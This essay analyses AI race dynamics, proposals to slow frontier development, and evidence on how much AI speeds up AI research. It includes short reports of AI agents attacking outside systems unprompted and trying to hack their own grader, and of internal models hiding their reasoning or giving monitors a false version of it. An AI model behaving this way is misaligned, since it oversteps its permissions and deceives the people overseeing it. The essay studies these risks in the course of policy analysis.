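Nuclear weapons are a strong reason to doubt that a lead of months would let one great power conquer another. They are much less effective at deterring smaller uses of a lead. A government could not credibly threaten nuclear war because a foreign company had taken over its software market, and it might not do so over a cyberattack on one of its AI laboratories.

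### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

*The Manhattan Trap* uses these dangers to argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. These are the two assumptions that make such a race attractive.

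If both assumptions are true, a race could easily cause a war. A rival that understood what was coming would try to steal the leader's AI or destroy it. The leader could avoid this if the rival did not understand the danger, but then the rival would not be racing either. The leader could also try to deceive the rival about its own progress, which would be very hard. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

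The assumptions also make losing control of the AI more dangerous. An AI that could defeat the armies of great powers could also defeat its owner's. It would probably also have to improve extremely quickly to give one state a decisive advantage, since rivals could keep up with slow progress. Fast progress would leave less time to develop ways of controlling it, and methods that worked on one version might fail on a much more capable one.

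Even an AI that obeyed its owners could help the few people in charge of it stage a coup, so a US victory over China in the race to AGI might end American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with these payoffs for one country.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
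|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

The country does best by matching its rival's choice. If the rival holds back, the country gets 10 from holding back and 2 from racing; if the rival races, it gets 0 from holding back and 1 from racing. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, it can expect 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so holding back is better when q is more than 1/9, or about 11%. On these numbers, even a poor system of inspections could create enough trust to prevent a race.

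The weakest premise is that racing is so much more dangerous than holding back. In another example from the same paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers equally disastrous, so it goes ahead. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would too, compared with 11% in the earlier example.

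A government that put the danger of building superintelligence at 1% would need to be 99% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If the risks of war and a coup brought the total danger to 50%, it would need to be only 50% sure. The assumptions behind the race do not settle which example is more realistic. They imply that losing control would be catastrophic, but not that it is likely, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is. The argument is therefore most persuasive to people who already think a race would probably end badly.

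The argument that inspections would be easy also looks weaker now. Katzke and Futerman observe that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses of a technology, and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy. They expected a superintelligence project to meet both conditions. But in 2026 the most likely builders are companies that sell AI to millions of customers, and they can use the same kinds of chips to serve those customers and to train a more powerful model. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspections would become harder if developers could train superintelligence with fewer chips or across many sites.

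### RAND's model of the race

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when two countries would race and when they could hold back. Each country chooses between a "baseline" strategy and an "accelerated" one that puts less effort into reducing risks. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice, and exactly one of them builds AGI first.

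The model has four quantities:

- A is the value of being first.
- B is the value of being second, which is smaller than A but still positive.
- x is the chance that a cautious country will be first if its rival accelerates. It is always less than one half.
- c is the cost to both countries if either accelerates. It covers dangers such as war, new weapons and loss of control.

If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. A country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance of gaining 100 and a 20% chance of gaining 20, so it can expect 84 minus the cost. Its cautious rival can expect 36 minus the cost. The table gives the results for a low and a high cost.

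| Choices | Payoffs if c = 10 | Payoffs if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 74 for the accelerator, 26 for the other | 54 for the accelerator, 6 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

With the low cost, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. It gets 74 instead of 60 if the other holds back, and 50 instead of 26 if the other accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 50, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

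With the high cost, a country that accelerates alone gets only 54, so neither country wants to be the first to abandon caution. But if one does, the other should follow, because it gets 30 by accelerating too and only 6 by holding back. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both accelerate. In either, neither country can gain by changing its choice alone.

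In general, racing is always the better choice when:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by improving its odds of being first. In the example it is 0.3 × 80, or 24, which lies between the two costs. If c is larger than the left side, both countries can hold back, provided they trust each other enough. A country should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c, which is 80% with a cost of 30 but only 10% with a cost of 240. RAND's model is therefore consistent with the optimism of *The Manhattan Trap* only if the shared danger is many times larger than the gain from racing.

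The two countries also have to agree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume they do but acknowledge that real governments may not. If one country rated the danger at 10 and the other rated it at 30, the first would accelerate and the second would have to follow, even though it did not want a race.

This happens partly because, in the model, one country accelerating is enough to cause the full harm, so a second racer adds no danger and loses nothing by joining in. Suppose instead that one racer causes a harm of 30 and two cause a harm of 60. A country facing a racer would then get 6 by staying cautious and 0 by joining, so caution would be the better choice whatever its rival did. Doubling the harm seems realistic if two reckless projects are about twice as likely as one to lose control of their AI.

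Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that takes many rounds, in which countries earn something from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Call the yearly return C if both are cautious and F for a country that accelerates alone, and let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given year. If each country sticks to one strategy, both can hold back when:

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

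With the low cost of 10, the second bracket is 14. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, caution has to earn about 1.6 more a year than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 14 more. Caution therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer. In both cases it has to be more profitable than accelerating alone, which is doubtful when customers prefer the best model.

Countries can make restraint more stable by threatening to accelerate if others cheat, but only if they can detect cheating and AGI is far enough away for the punishment to hurt. By late 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive was forecasting an internal AGI within months, the threat would have had little time to work.

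### A lead as time for safety work

A leader that could not safely dominate anyone might still use its lead to slow down. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated about a 20% chance that AI would take over if the leading developer had a three-month lead, and a lower chance if it had two or three years. This is one researcher's judgement, and extra time helps only if the developer uses it for safety work, but a risk that high makes a short lead look less attractive.

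Anthropic made a similar case for a longer lead in its May 2026 paper on competition with China. The company thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tighten controls on chips and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. China would then not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

That lead is partly meant to reduce the pressure to cut corners. Anthropic expects companies in a very close race to release models before testing them properly, and governments to avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind. It also considers Chinese laboratories less careful. Only three of the top 13 had published any safety test results by 2025. In a US government body's test using a common trick for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

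Anthropic also wants democracies to have time to set the rules for advanced AI before authoritarian governments can use it for surveillance and repression. It expects armed forces to start using some new abilities within weeks, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software. It thinks China would be more willing to negotiate about safety and trade if it were well behind. Its paper describes competition as a continuing struggle that neither side wins for good.

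A lead long enough for safety work is also long enough to frighten a rival. Katzke and Futerman say that China and Russia could reasonably see Amodei's earlier call for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" as a threat. A two-year American lead might make China more willing to negotiate or to sabotage data centres. Anthropic's case would be stronger if it included a way to reassure China about how the United States would use such a lead.

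*A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay in The Cairo Review, also argues that American efforts to slow Chinese AI impede an international safety framework. If so, the controls that create time for safety work also make it harder to agree on how to use that time.

### Amodei's proposals to slow down

Four months after Anthropic called for a longer American lead, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack into the software that graded their work. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could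 take over much of the internet.

He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful AI. By 2026, he wrote, they were a "gold mine of insight" into what could go wrong. He believed an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check its safety work and report incidents. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then seek whatever agreement they could verify with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The limits on pace would need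 government help, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

The follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced AI. Amodei still rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

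Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called this "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would have used up half of a three-month lead.

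Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help build more capable ones. This is a much smaller sacrifice. If the new model would make research twice as fast as the old one, 14 days of work with the old model would equal seven with the new one, so Anthropic would lose only a week of progress. Lotz reports that Amodei presents the rule as a small first step.

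The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports many of these policies but doubts Anthropic's wider strategy of leading the industry while setting an example on safety. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that by leading, Anthropic encourages its rivals to build superintelligence faster as well as to copy its safety practices, which he says are still badly inadequate. He adds that a company can also set an example from second place. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field and that the strategy partly works for a company that is behind, but thinks the leader has more influence.

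### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also proposed industry-wide limits on AI development in November 2026, with perplexity as the common measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. The company has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

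Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Lower numbers mean better predictions, so companies could agree not to train a model below a certain perplexity until they had met particular safety standards.

A limit based on perplexity alone, which measures how well a model predicts text, would be easier to check than a promise to be careful, and it might help governments draw the red lines that deterrence by sabotage lacks. But it would miss some dangerous progress. After the initial training, companies reward models for completing tasks, which can make them much better at hacking or research without making them better at predicting ordinary text. This may be why the proposed limits would depend only partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief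 Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026).

A company that supports shared limits also gives up little until its rivals accept them. OpenAI could sincerely prefer that everyone slow down and still refuse to do so alone, as countries do in RAND's model when they cannot trust each other. Anthropic's six-week delay is more convincing evidence of restraint because it did not depend on what OpenAI did.

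### Whether slowing down would hand the lead to China

Bessent's objection to a pause was that China would not pause too. How much this matters depends on the size of the American lead. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead and slow to half their normal speed, while Chinese companies keep their pace. The Chinese companies catch up after 24 months. By then the Americans have made 12 months' worth of progress, so they have gained 12 extra months for safety work. If they slow to a quarter of their normal speed, the Chinese companies catch up after 16 months, but the Americans still gain 12 extra months.

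A leader can therefore delay by no more than the length of its lead before a rival that keeps its pace catches up. Amodei wants a year or two for safety research, the same length as the lead Anthropic wants over China. But in May 2026 Anthropic described the actual lead as "at least several months", which would not be enough.

The calculation is too pessimistic if Chinese companies make much of their progress by copying American models, because slowing the leader would then slow them too. Tighter controls on chips would also help, and Amodei supports three bills on the subject. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. China might still overtake an American industry that slowed down for several years, even if Chinese companies rely on copying and face tighter chip controls.

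China might also agree to slow down. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and warn that an American race could provoke China into racing too. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, urged both governments to discuss loss of control and the pace of development at talks in September 2026, but did not expect a treaty. The White House has since announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help keep a misunderstanding from becoming a war, but it does not limit what either country builds.

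### Models that companies cannot safely release

A leader can hardly use its lead if it does not trust its best model. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

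Some of these models' abilities are already public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. But the sources said that the most advanced models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a false version of it. Because training rewards success at tasks, more capable models find more ways to cheat.

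The sources were anonymous and disagreed about how serious the problem was. Some thought the companies could fix it, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Both companies' public statements are consistent with the report that safety concerns are holding some models back. OpenAI told Mills that its new requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage.

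Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently. Customers would get products built with the models' help, such as new scientific results, without using the models themselves. This would make it harder for criminals to misuse the models and for competitors to copy them. But Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It would not protect anyone from a model that escaped its developer's control, and a company could still use the model to build a more powerful one.

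Secrecy could also alarm other countries. A company that withheld a dangerous model out of caution could look much the same to the Chinese government as one secretly preparing to use it.

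## How much AI speeds up AI research

People who think a lead of months would be decisive expect AI to speed up AI research so much that a few months will bring years of progress. AI already writes most of the code at leading companies, but coding is only part of research. In November 2026, the most thorough outside assessment estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. It is still unclear whether this speed-up will compound or fade.

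### Returns to research

Better AI can do more research, but research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates both effects with an imaginary project in which AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

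Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers. The two researchers need three months to write them, and if the number of papers needed keeps tripling with each doubling, each doubling takes longer than the last. If the next doubling takes only three papers, they need a month and a half. If the number needed then keeps growing by half with each doubling, efficiency would in theory become infinite after eight months, though physical limits would slow progress before then.

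The standard model uses a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Forethought also counts improvements in ability, by converting them into the number of extra copies of the old AI that would do the same amount of research.

For efficiency to double once, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. Dividing by two gives the time each doubling takes relative to the last:

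2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 30 days.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 40 days | 30 days | 21 days |
| Third doubling | 54 days | 30 days | 15 days |
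| Fourth doubling | 73 days | 30 days | 11 days |
| Fifth doubling | 98 days | 30 days | 7.5 days |
| Time for all of the first ten doublings | 4.4 years | 10 months | 99 days |

Ten doublings would make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. If r is 2, a rival three months behind would still be near the start when the leader finished. If r is 0.7, the leader would take more than four years, and the same rival would finish three months later.

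Progress could still be fast for a while even if it were slowing. With r at 0.7, software would become about 32 times as efficient in the first 300 days. Forethought compares this very roughly with a year's improvement in the best AI in 2025, when developers were also getting more and better chips.

The starting speed therefore matters as well as r. Forethought estimates that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in 2025, and guesses that full automation of research might cut the doubling time to a month or two. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up paper, also accounts for how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. If the limit were only three doublings away, progress would stop at eight times the original efficiency, whatever the value of r.

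### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past human research. If the total effort in a field has doubled twice while its algorithms have become eight times as efficient (three doublings), r is 3/2, or 1.5. Forethought reports Epoch AI's central estimates of r for five fields, which imply the following changes in doubling time if AI took over the research.

| Field | r | Each doubling's length relative to the last |
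|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Learning by trial and error (reinforcement learning) | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | 0.61 |
| Optimisation (linear programming) | 1.1 | 0.94 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, which suggests that progress would accelerate. But the estimate for image recognition, which Forethought considers the most relevant of the five, ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. Each doubling could therefore take between a third less time and a fifth more time than the last. In a preliminary internal analysis, Epoch AI estimated that r is at least as high for language models as for image recognition.

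The data behind these figures are also poor. Epoch AI used the number of researchers to measure effort, but the average researcher may have become better or worse over the years. For image recognition, it measured how much compute developers needed to train a system, but the feedback in Forethought's model depends on how much they need to run one. Forethought replies that developers can also use more efficient training to build larger, more capable systems.

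Both Forethought papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the evidence for accelerating returns suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models leave out important factors.

### Experiments need compute

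Compute may be the most important omission. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and adding more researchers does not increase the supply of chips. Training a new model can also take months, however quickly its designers think. The historical estimates of r do not show the effect of these limits because compute grew along with the number of researchers. If the extra chips produced some of the progress, r would be lower for a project with a fixed supply.

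Suppose that doubling the number of AI researchers, without adding chips, multiplies their output by 2^a instead of 2, where a is between 0 and 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1/a. If a is 0.5, r has to exceed 2. With Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, each doubling would take 16% longer than the last.

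Forethought answers that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a test that once needed 1,000 chips needs only 500, the same data centre can run twice as many tests. This helps if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, but much less if they have to test ideas on the largest models, which keep growing.

An experiment in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggests that both are partly true. Anthropic had a group of AI agents work on whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in safety research. The score was the share they closed of the gap between what the weak supervisor could achieve alone and what the strong model could achieve with correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents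 designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

### Coding and staff productivity

Anthropic has published more data than its competitors on how AI helps its staff. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is based on lines of code regardless of their value.

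More code also requires more review, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, so it now uses Claude as an additional reviewer. A test on past incidents found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them.

Staff estimate a smaller gain in their own output. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and notes that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls thought the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR considered the result very loose evidence.

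Claude's gains are largest on tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how inefficient the original code is, and that real training speeds up far less.

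Models are worse at deciding what to try next. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked various Claude models to choose the next step without knowing the outcome. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had ended, then compared each choice with the researcher's. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's choice better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' choices better only about 20% of the time.

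Anthropic argues that judgement about which research to pursue may matter less than it seems, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal while people still chose the direction. But the company also says it has far more new ideas than it can pursue, and choosing badly among them would waste scarce compute.

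### The overall pace at Anthropic

The most thorough evidence on overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear goals. But they would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports.

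The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's scores may also have risen unusually slowly before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later acceleration.

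If AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but one researcher it interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, which fits Amodei's statement that AI began to drive much faster progress around the summer of 2026.

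Staff could feel 12 times faster while the overall pace of progress only doubles, because they still have to wait for training runs and experiments. Suppose staff work takes up 55% of the time needed to improve a model, and waiting takes up the other 45%. If staff become 12 times as fast, their work shrinks to about 5% of the original time, and the whole process takes about half as long as before. Even infinitely fast staff would make the process only 2.2 times as fast. Computer scientists call this principle Amdahl's law. The 55% is only an illustration, and companies can reduce the waiting time too.

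Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) says no clear bottlenecks stand in the way of further acceleration, but acknowledges that Anthropic removed the analysis of them. The public therefore has little basis for ruling out a bottleneck.

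In a public document in August, Anthropic said more cautiously that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, a private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research. AI must also plausibly be the cause of the speedup. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" these conditions. Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the missing evidence. METR's comparison does not quite settle the matter, because its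 baseline may have been a slow period and the policy requires a comparison with the fastest one.

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The doubling at Anthropic does not show that the acceleration will compound, because adding many AI assistants to a research team should speed it up even if r is below 1, in which case progress would later fade. The model also assumes that AI does all the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

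### Public models

Public models provide a partial check on these internal figures. Epoch AI reports that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 14 points a year after OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, up from six points a year before. The faster rise was linear, with no sign of an explosion on this scale.

The straight line may hide a modest acceleration. The record rose about 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025 (from 136.6 to 150.3), then about 18 points a year until June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the record reached 162.5. The later rate is 1.4 times the earlier one, the same ratio METR found when it included models from all developers. But no public model had beaten Claude Fable 5 by early August, and counting those weeks reduces the later rate to about 15 points a year. Each score is also uncertain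 by about three points either way.

These scores predate GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, so they don't cover the autumn. They also leave out internal models, which account for much of the acceleration at Anthropic. Mowshowitz concedes that, judging by the public models alone, progress could have jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Including the internal models makes a lasting acceleration more likely.

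METR offers two explanations for the difference between 1.4 and 1.9. Earlier tests may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tailor its models to such tests less than other developers do, which would make its figures more reliable than theirs.

The length of tasks that AI can complete is also limited evidence of acceleration. Anthropic says this length has been doubling about every four months, instead of every seven. Its examples are a four-minute task in March 2024, a 90-minute task a year later and a 12-hour task a year after that. The first increase implies a doubling every 2.7 months and the second a doubling every four, so growth slowed across these examples. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and METR's tests can hardly measure tasks much longer than 16 hours.

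### Google DeepMind and other companies

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in October, which points the other way, although Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also found that AI was automating parts of the research. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate.

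But in November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. Faisal reports that AI now helps the company's researchers design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process runs without people.

Both accounts could be true. AI might help Google finish models sooner or make them cheaper to run without changing how quickly their best abilities improve. Google also released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon, and AI may have contributed more to those. But the October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers because it is more specific, while "a major factor" could mean anything from a slight speed-up to a very large one.

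Google's engineers face limits on using rival coding tools and are short of compute, which may also have kept Google from gaining as much from AI as Anthropic has. Companies with similar models could therefore gain very different amounts from using them in research. If Anthropic's pace has doubled while Google's has not, that difference alone could give Anthropic a lead.

Anthropic expects much more automation soon. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. OpenAI warned in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). These companies have better information than outsiders, but they also have an interest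 in persuading investors that their models will improve quickly.

METR's findings make those expectations more credible. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That is well below METR's central estimate, though METR's plausible range starts at 1.3.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

A company could measure how much AI speeds up its researchers by withholding its best models from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks. It could then compare those teams' discoveries with those of the other teams, instead of asking people how much faster they felt. This would slow the company's progress somewhat, but much less than a pause would.

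It could measure the compute bottleneck similarly, by giving some teams more chips and others more AI researchers. If extra AI researchers produced few useful discoveries without extra chips, *a* would be low and a software-only explosion unlikely. A commenter on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* would rather study the obstacles to automating real research, such as AI's need for large amounts of data and its difficulty learning on the job. Such studies would show how close full automation is, but the chip experiments would still be needed to show what might happen after it.

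To estimate r for language models, developers could measure every few months how much compute they need to train a model of a fixed ability. They would also have to record the human work, AI work and experimental compute that went into each improvement. If efficiency kept doubling faster and faster while the supply of chips stayed the same, r would be high enough for an explosion. If the doubling time shortened once and then began to lengthen, the speed-up would be fading.

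Anthropic already has some of this information, since its estimates of algorithmic progress are among the evidence it removed from METR's assessment. It could show them to a government body without publishing them. The tests also need work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

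METR's assessment would be more informative if outside evaluators repeated it every few months, at Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as Anthropic. If progress rose from two to four times the old rate without much more compute, that would be strong evidence that AI's contribution was compounding. If it stayed at twice the old rate while AI took over more of the work, the most likely explanation would be a bottleneck that AI researchers could not remove.

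## How quickly rivals match the leader

A company that doubles the pace of its research will pull away only if its rivals can't do the same or copy its results. On broad tests in 2026, the best Chinese models were usually four to eight months behind the best American ones, and some American companies were just as far behind. Rivals stay close partly by learning from one another's publications, former employees and public models. They would learn less from a company that hid its best models.

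### Measuring a lag

A single benchmark, or standard test for AI, can't track progress for long, because models soon get nearly every question right. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by putting 41 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI works out the benchmarks' relative difficulty from the results of models that have taken several of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which comes from educational testing, where students may sit different exams.

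The index gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A model's expected score is roughly:

1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model 20 points above the difficulty scores 88%, and one 20 points below scores 12%. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

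To convert gaps in scores into months, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available on a given day and finds the last date when the best American model was no better. It treats scores within one point as equal. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model beat it until May 2024, a lag of 14 months. That was the longest lag between 2023 and the end of 2025. The shortest was four months and the average was seven.

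This lag is backward-looking because it measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous blogger, defines a forward-looking lag as the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two lags are equal if the follower stays a fixed time behind on the same path, but the forward-looking lag is longer if the leader is pulling away.

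The backward-looking lag can therefore stay the same while a leader pulls far ahead. Suppose the leader has been gaining 14 points a year, the recent pace on Epoch's index, and the follower is five months behind, a gap of about six points. If the leader then speeds up tenfold and the follower does not, the lag stays at five months for another five months, because the follower is still reaching scores the leader reached before it sped up. At the end of those five months, the gap is 58 points.

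### Lags between companies

Epoch AI has used its scores to compare countries and types of model, and the table uses them to compare companies. It takes each company's highest-scoring public model in Epoch's data from 1 September 2026. The shorter lag starts at the release of the first record-holder that scored higher than that model, and the longer lag starts at the release of the last record-holder that scored lower.

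| Company | Model | Score | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | Set the record |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | Set the record |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.3 to 6.2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 4.9 to 5.8 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.2 to 8.0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 155.2 | 6.2 to 8.0 |
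| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 5.9 to 7.8 |

Google, xAI and Meta were no closer to the record than the leading Chinese companies, even though they had far more chips. The order among all these companies means little, since each score could be off by about three points, or two and a half months of progress. But as a group they were clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

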